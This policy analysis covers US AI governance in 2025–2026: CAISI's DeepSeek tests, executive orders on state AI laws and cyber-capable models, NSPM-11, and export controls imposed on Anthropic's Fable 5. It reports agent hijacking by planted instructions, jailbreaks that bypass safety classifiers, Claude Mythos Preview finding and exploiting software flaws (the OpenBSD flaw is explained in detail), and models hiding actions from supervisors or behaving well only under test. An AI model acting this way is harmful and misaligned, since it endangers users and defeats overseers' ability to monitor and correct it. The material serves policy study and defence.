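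NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. This result can help a newsroom or school choose a model, but CAISI did not report whether reading the models' answers changed anyone's mind.

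In its security tests, CAISI examined whether malicious instructions could hijack AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to bypass a model's safeguards. With the jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These tests are directly relevant to misuse, and they show that CAISI could publish clear figures on safeguards when it chose to.

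Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". The gap between the best American and Chinese models was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. The same result could have been the main finding of a report about danger, because much of the skill that helps a model on cyber tests would also help it attack a real network. NIST later published CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4, which solved 32% of the problems on one cyber benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%, so by that measure the American model was most in need of a check for offensive cyber capability.

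Concern about Chinese models was still reasonable. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models on sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and a model with weak safeguards does more harm as more people use it.

### The reasons for avoiding binding rules

Vice President JD Vance made the administration's fullest case against regulation at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. His main concern was that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He credited America's lead to its open regulatory environment and predicted that more than half of the roughly $700 billion expected to be spent on AI in 2028 would go to the United States.

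Vance also argued that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". He cited the European Union's privacy law, which he said burdens smaller firms with endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, leading some to block European users. This is a serious objection to rules that apply to every developer, but a weak one to Biden's reporting duty, because the Commerce Department had expected it to cover at most 15 companies, all of them well-resourced.

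Vance said that protecting a child from an online predator is different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion "that the government thinks is misinformation". This free speech argument has force against rules on content, but much less against testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent. In the procurement order, Trump concluded more broadly that federal officials should hesitate to regulate how privately sold AI models work.

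Competition with China is a theme in almost all of these documents. On its *AI Action Plan* web page, the White House describes a race in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". According to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance told the audience that hostile states had used AI to censor speech and create propaganda, and he promised to block such efforts.

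Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), but he also conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

Almost all of these reasons concern the burden of regulation. Vance and Trump did not argue that voluntary testing would catch a dangerous model, or explain what officials should do if a company refused it. They also objected to Executive Order 14110 partly because of the rules that might follow it. The Action Plan says the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That worry is fair, since Biden had promised binding obligations, but it is more a reason to oppose those later rules than to oppose a duty to file reports.

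### The order against state AI laws

With no federal duty on developers, states began to write their own rules. On 11 December 2025 Trump responded with Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He objected that 50 different sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for start-ups. He also said that some states were forcing companies to build bias into their models and that some state laws reached beyond state borders. The only example he named was a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

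An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" laws. States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state's not passing such laws, or agreeing not to enforce them.

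AI Law Wiki's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* lists the task force among the actions that followed, and calls this order the most consequential of Trump's AI orders for federal-state relations.

Trump also asked two advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state ones. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety and on states' own use of AI, along with most state rules on data centres. He made no explicit exception for state laws on dangerous capabilities.

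Critics objected that Trump was trying to remove binding state rules without supplying federal ones. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, accused him of approving a "Wild West for AI" as New York adopted the RAISE Act, a transparency law for AI developers. The state went ahead despite the order, which shows that the order did not remove state rules by itself. But the critics were right that Trump had not supplied binding federal rules. He had ended the reporting duty in January, and in December he left any "minimally burdensome national standard" to Congress.

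The order comes closest to a federal replacement when it tells the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. It requires the chairman only to open a proceeding on whether to adopt one, within 90 days of the Commerce Department's list of state laws. Trump told the department to include laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, so a state law that copied Biden's reporting duty would probably be listed.

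## Executive Order 14409 and its limit to cyber capabilities

In 2025, Trump removed obligations on AI developers. In June 2026, he signed an order inviting them to show the government their most capable models before release. The main cause was Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, which was far better than its predecessors at breaking into software.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

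An attack on software usually needs a vulnerability (a flaw in the code) and an exploit (a working way to use that flaw). In March, Anthropic had written that its best model was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but Mythos Preview could both find and exploit them.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked Mythos Preview in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to work. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to check for them, and wrote up what it found, with an exploit if it could make one. It found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

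The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver confirms which numbered pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of each confirmed range was plausible, but not the start. Mythos Preview found that an attacker could send a start number about two billion away from the real ones. The arithmetic would overflow, and OpenBSD would treat that number as both below the gap and above everything already received. It would then delete the only entry in its list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

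The researchers also asked models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser, which its maker had since patched, into working exploits. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a remote machine and had a complete exploit by morning. Carlini and colleagues had not trained the model specifically for these tasks and attributed its success to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

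Outsiders could not check most of these findings at first, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. But the British government's AI Security Institute tested the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the institute also found the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. The research group Epoch AI compared about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits.

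Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the general public. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June and that Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations. Anthropic also discussed the model's abilities with US officials, although no federal AI instrument then in force required it to restrict the release or to tell the government anything.

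### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was the federal office best prepared for a model like this. It had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that it had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. xAI had not signed the July 2023 commitments. Meta and Amazon had signed them but had no announced testing agreements.

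NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Experts elsewhere in government advise CAISI through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce.

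The number is hard to interpret because it combines tests done before and after release, and NIST did not list the models or summarise the results. It does show that voluntary access was already routine before Trump's order. The agreements gave CAISI no power to delay a release.

### From the cancelled signing to the signed order

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the lead in responding to Mythos. Soon after Anthropic's announcement, he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risks. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent complained that a senior White House cyber official was moving too slowly. He spoke of "a very important calculus here between innovation and safety" in remarks quoted by The Daily Signal.

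Some officials considered going much further than a voluntary scheme. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying whether future models should go through a process "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market until its maker shows it is safe and effective, so a similar process for AI models would have meant licensing. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that other officials quickly played the idea down, including the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's main AI adviser until March.

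LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, summarises a Politico report that divided Trump's advisers into three camps. Sacks wanted as little intervention as possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, because foreign adversaries might use them as weapons. Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look. The draft order followed their approach and would have invited developers to provide models 90 days before release.

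Trump planned to sign the draft on 21 May, with AI executives present, but called off the ceremony that day. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of" the order and thought it "could have been a blocker". He said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Some of Nextgov's sources said the ceremony was called off because several of the invited executives could not come.

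Lobbying probably mattered more than their schedules. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke to Trump between the Wednesday evening and the Thursday morning. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", according to Tech Policy Press. The Washington Times (2026) reported more specific industry concerns that a 90-day window could delay products and stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that run their own safety tests. OpenAI reportedly supported the draft.

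A voluntary window cannot slow down a company that declines to use it, so Trump's objection is a little odd unless companies expected to suffer consequences for declining. Many of them seem to have expected that.

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order within days. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, executives at several of the largest AI companies told officials that models would keep getting more powerful and that the White House could not put off a decision forever. Aides cut the window from 90 days to 30 and made few other substantive changes. Trump decided that enough of the industry would accept 30 days, approved the text on the night of 1 June, and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

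### Section 3, clause by clause

All the provisions on AI models are in section 3 of the signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to carry them out in consultation with NIST and several White House offices.

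Clause (a) requires the agencies to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Biden's 2023 order had used the amount of computing in a model's training as a provisional threshold, which a developer could calculate for itself. Under Trump's order, a developer cannot know whether its model is covered unless the government tells it, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". Secrecy has an advantage, because a published test would show attackers which skills worry the NSA and let developers train models to score just below the threshold.

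The order has the director of the NSA make "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read strictly, the phrase refers to setting the threshold, but most commentators took it to include deciding which models cross it. The difference hardly matters if the same agency sets a secret threshold and interprets a secret test. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the order chose an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. In the Associated Press article *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, O'Brien (2026) reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called so much discretion a "dangerous precedent" that could let the government turn the policy against companies it was fighting with, like Anthropic.

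Companies cannot opt out of being assessed. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute: "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." He is right, but the order attaches no duty to the label. The NSA can test a model that is on sale by using it like any other customer, but it needs the developer's help to test an unreleased one.

**Clause (b): the voluntary framework.** The agencies must design a framework through which developers "would be able to" do three things.

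A developer can ask whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules to protect trade secrets and prevent leaks by insiders. The developer can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get early access to the model, such as banks or power companies.

The 30-day window runs up to the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many news reports described it as the 30 days before public release, which may come much later. Suppose a company plans to give a covered model to several banks on 1 September and to the public in November. The government's window could open on 2 August and would close before the banks got access. If the company released the model directly to the public, the wording would not fit, although the agencies designing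 the framework could deal with that case.

The window is also a maximum, so two days of access would comply. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects responses from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Theo Bearman, a researcher there, noted that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies gave them. He wanted the framework to specify how companies should act on the findings before releasing a model any further, which the order does not do.

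Thirty days is too short to repair much software. Anthropic's policy was to publish details of the flaws Mythos Preview found up to 135 days after reporting them, to give software makers time to respond. Even the abandoned 90-day window was shorter. Matthew Ferren assessed the order for the Council on Foreign Relations in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, as did Nguyen. Ferren saw the order as an attempt to give defenders a head start, but doubted that the head start would last. He wrote that finding flaws is often the easy part, that school districts and water plants struggle to install patches at all, and that other models may soon match what Mythos can do.

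The joint choice of partners may matter commercially. A bank with early access can fix its systems before rivals know what is wrong with theirs, and a security company can build products around the new model. It is difficult for the government to help decide who receives a powerful model first without favoring some companies, although the administration insisted in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The order gives no criteria for choosing partners and does not settle who prevails if the developer and the government disagree.

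Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The clause limits only section 3. It did not change any statute, including the export control law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later.

Executive Order 14409 names one dangerous capability and sets up a test for it. It does not require companies to submit models or report results, and officials cannot use it to stop a release.

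### The reasons for keeping it voluntary

On the day of the signing, the White House posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", because "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". This is a reason not to inspect every model, but it does not explain why the government should depend on consent for the few it has identified as dangerous through its own classified test.

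The fact sheet contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's "working hand-in-hand" with industry. One practical argument for working with industry is that, as Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out, only the companies can see what their newest models do. Nguyen thought success would depend less on the legal text than on whether both sides treated access as real collaboration. Ferren expected the leading American companies to take part, if only to forestall stricter rules later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

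Legal authority was another constraint, although officials did not mention it. Trump cited only his general powers under "the Constitution and the laws". He would have needed a specific statute to require companies to hand over models, and the obvious candidate was the Defense Production Act, which Republicans had attacked Biden for using.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year". His criticism is largely fair, although the new order addresses fewer dangers than the old one. Biden's order required companies to report on several dangers and told the Energy Department to develop tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, among others. Trump's order provides for government tests of cyber capabilities only, and does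 not require companies to report.

### The parts that bind

Most of Executive Order 14409 consists of binding instructions to agencies. Within 30 days, by 2 July, the Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems had to prioritise cyber defence. The Department of Homeland Security had to issue its directives to civilian agencies and help hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms that they are real and decides which patches are most urgent. Companies can choose whether to join the clearinghouse.

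The clearinghouse is a more direct response than the review window to the problem Mythos created, because defenders facing thousands of new flaws need to know which to fix first. But the order came with no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* questions why the Treasury leads the clearinghouse when much of the government's cyber expertise is elsewhere, and suggests that Bessent's own efforts since April partly explain the choice.

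Section 4 deals with prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It cites existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, and mentions people who use AI agents to take data for a criminal purpose. The section changes what prosecutors work on, but it does not create a crime or place a duty on the model's developer.

### The threshold that only measures hacking

Under clause (a), only a model's cyber capabilities determine whether it is covered. Bearman called the focus "understandable" but wanted the threshold to also take account of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and of a model's ability to speed up AI research on its own. He argued that the government might otherwise not see non-cyber risks before they materialised.

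For large general models, the gap in coverage may be smaller than it looks. Mythos Preview became good at hacking because it became better at coding and reasoning in general, and a model with those strengths may well be strong in biology too. Many models that are dangerous for other reasons will therefore probably also cross the cyber threshold. But the order would have the NSA measure only their hacking ability, without assigning anyone to measure their biological capabilities. A specialised model trained on DNA and useless for writing code would never be covered, even if it greatly helped someone design a pathogen.

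Joe O'Brien, also of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, raised the problem of models that companies keep for themselves. Developers use their best models internally, often long before release, and may decide never to sell one because it is too easy to misuse or too valuable for their own research. Clause (b) lets a developer ask about a model "under development", so a company could volunteer an internal model. But the 30-day window depends on a planned release to partners, and a model kept internal has no such date. O'Brien wanted the NSA to test powerful internal models whether or not companies plan to release them.

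The case for limiting the threshold to cyber capabilities is that their danger had just been demonstrated. Officials could point to thousands of real flaws in software that banks and hospitals used every day. There was no comparable public evidence that a model had helped an amateur make a biological weapon, and testing this by experiment would be unethical. The NSA also has extensive expertise in hacking but no particular expertise in biological viruses. Nguyen favoured a wider definition covering autonomous operations and scientific reasoning, but conceded that too broad a threshold would exhaust the few people able to do the testing. The draft nearly failed in May, and a broader one might not have been adopted.

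These are good reasons to test for hacking first, but they give weaker support to a definition that officials cannot widen without a new order. Biden's 2024 memorandum named four capabilities and let the testers add more. Mythos also shows the risk of waiting for a dangerous capability to be demonstrated before testing for it. Anthropic's previous model almost never managed to develop an exploit on its own, while Mythos did so routinely. The classified test would not detect a similar leap in biology.

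### Who still tested for biological and chemical risks

CAISI remained the main federal channel. Lutnick's 2025 mission statement for it had named biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the AI Action Plan had added nuclear, radiological and explosive risks. The May 2026 announcement referred only to "national security-related capabilities and risks", although HPCwire's *Commerce's CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Testing Pacts* (2026) described the tests as covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers. A company could therefore offer the same model to the NSA's process to test its hacking capabilities and to CAISI to test its chemistry capabilities, or it could decline both.

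Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, had given the Department of Energy a much firmer assignment, to test for nuclear and radiological risks. Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026, three days after signing the cyber order. The department can still run such tests under its general powers, and the experts on the TRAINS Taskforce can still help CAISI. But the rescission removed the public presidential instruction assigning biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological tests to agencies. Only Lutnick's mission statement and the recommendations in the Action Plan remained in public.

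### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

The document that replaced Biden's memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is about the AI systems that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use themselves. Its main purpose is to get the most advanced models to them faster and from several suppliers. It also requires that every system they adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each term:

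- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside the system's intended use.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary.

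The last two, controllability and steerability, come closer to covering evasion of oversight than anything in the cyber order does. An intelligence agency might use a model to sort intercepted messages. If the model hid some of its actions from the analysts supervising it, they could not monitor it properly, and it would fail the definition of controllability. If it behaved well only when it detected a test, it would probably fail on steerability, because its training would not have given it the intended objectives.

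Trump told agencies to prioritise research on all four properties. The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI systems. Steerability is likely to be the hardest property to measure, since researchers have no dependable way to read a model's objectives. The memorandum does not set a pass mark for any of the four properties. It also does not call for checks on models that the government has no plans to use, so a developer would not breach it by publicly releasing a model that had deceived its testers.

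Trump was at least as concerned about control by suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade a system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. During its dispute with Anthropic in February, the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" but kept using its model, Claude, while it looked for a replacement. A commander has good reason not to want a supplier to switch off a system during an operation. But the developer may be the first to discover that a model is misbehaving, and under this rule it would have to persuade the government to act rather than withdraw the model itself.

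The memorandum affects companies through their federal contracts. As far as the law permits, agencies must terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expected the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

Trump also appears to have ended the companion framework that banned agencies from removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons, since he rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The new memorandum has no such ban. It orders an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, along with a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, any of which could restore the ban. It also requires agencies to respect civil liberties and holds commanders responsible for doing so, but the Electronic Privacy Information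 Center dismissed these passages as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

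## Export controls and release requests in June and July 2026

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two newest models off the market. Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to offer its next models only to customers the government had approved. Both companies complied, although only Anthropic would have faced legal penalties for refusing.

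### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work.

Fable 5's safeguards depended partly on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak that got past them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

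The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding, and its statement that night did not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model.

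Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes its requirement that Anthropic get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Officials reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply.

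American citizens and permanent residents could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. The R Street Institute pointed out that people sign up for such services with little more than an email address and can disguise their location with cheap software.

The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

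### The evidence about the jailbreak

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Officials were worried about offensive cyber capability because Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and a jailbroken Fable 5 might do the same for anyone. Sacks claimed the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". But the government did not publish Amazon's report or any test of its own, and Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

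Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company said this had exposed a few minor, known flaws. It distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one kind of behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, even though the US government, the British AI Security Institute and others had helped test its safeguards for thousands of hours before launch.

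Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact Anthropic had not mentioned on 12 June. Every model Anthropic tested could also write such code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. But Fable 5 could do far more than the other models if its safeguards failed completely, and an official could reasonably see a small bypass, found within days of the launch, as a sign that worse ones would follow. Anthropic itself expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. That argument would apply to any very capable model with imperfect safeguards, however, and the company said every safeguard in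 the industry was imperfect. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making a similar case. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, said the information Fable 5 gave was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

The government gave its best answer in July, when Under Secretary Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. But CAISI's view, at least as Anthropic reported it, gives him little support, because its researchers had tested both the original and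 the later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### From the partial release to the end of the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again to say that the company had made "significant progress". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under export control.

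The version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model, because the government had approved every organisation on the list, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also stopped harmless requests more often during coding and debugging, and passed them to an older model.

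The company also promised to give officials earlier access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would report serious jailbreaks to the government and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The Atlantic Council noted that the two sides had negotiated all this in private, which left no clear guidance for the next company.

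Once the official control ended, Anthropic could legally offer Mythos 5 to anyone. But the company still acted as if it needed permission, limiting the model to a set of approved American organisations and "coordinating" with the government about adding others, including foreign partners.

### What counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security sends to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department often uses them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but that a letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Kessler told Congress that these letters do not need the agreement of the State,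 Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

A licence requirement applies only when a controlled item is exported. Export law covers goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), noted that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also did not identify the items that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was supposed to be needed to develop, produce or use.

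The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines exports to include sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second kind, called a "deemed export", counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Suppose Anthropic employs a Brazilian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa. If it lets her copy the weights of a controlled model, that counts as an export to Brazil under US law, even if she never leaves California. The rule no longer applies to her if she becomes a US permanent resident, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* guidance explains.

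Suppose her brother, a student in Ohio who is also Brazilian, asks Fable 5 to check his homework. The model runs on a server, and he receives a few paragraphs of text. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016), a "release" happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either with them in speech or writing. The student has seen neither the model's weights nor its code, so this does not seem to be a release unless the answer itself contains controlled information.

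The bureau had long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown cited three of its advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. All three were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

### The category for model weights

The bureau usually controls a technology by adding it to a public list, where each category has a number and a description, so any company can check whether its product is covered. The AI diffusion rule had created a category for model weights, 4E091, but the department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

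The Commerce Department had stopped enforcing the diffusion rule without formally repealing it, so the rule's control on weights technically still existed. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, assumed that the control had disappeared with the rule. A year after enforcement stopped, a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury explained that the diffusion rule, including its control on weights, therefore remained legally in effect.

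When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic a month after that decision, the category for model weights formally existed but had no practical effect. Reviving it would have been embarrassing, since Kessler had called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It would also have achieved little, because the diffusion rule had not restricted the use of models over the internet.

### The case that the directive was lawful

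Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the public record contained some factual support for that risk, given the models' reported capabilities.

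Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He thought it best fit controls on model weights, though these would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. To extend the controls to customers, the government could argue that some of a model's answers are themselves technology. If a model tells a user in Moscow how to build an export-controlled hacking tool, controlled information has plainly left the country.

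The government could also point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A foreign laboratory might obtain much of Fable 5's ability this way without having access to its weights. Anthropic would have found it awkward to dispute this, because it had often warned that Chinese companies were distilling its models.

### The case that it was not

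The Harvard Law Review essay answered both arguments about customers. Lutnick had restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers, and the bureau had said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The essay compared distillation to reverse engineering. Skilled people can sometimes work backwards from a finished program, called object code, to the source code a programmer wrote, but the rule on deemed exports still exempts object code.

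That comparison helps only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. But a Fable 5 user abroad receives even less than object code, so the government's position is not much stronger for those users.

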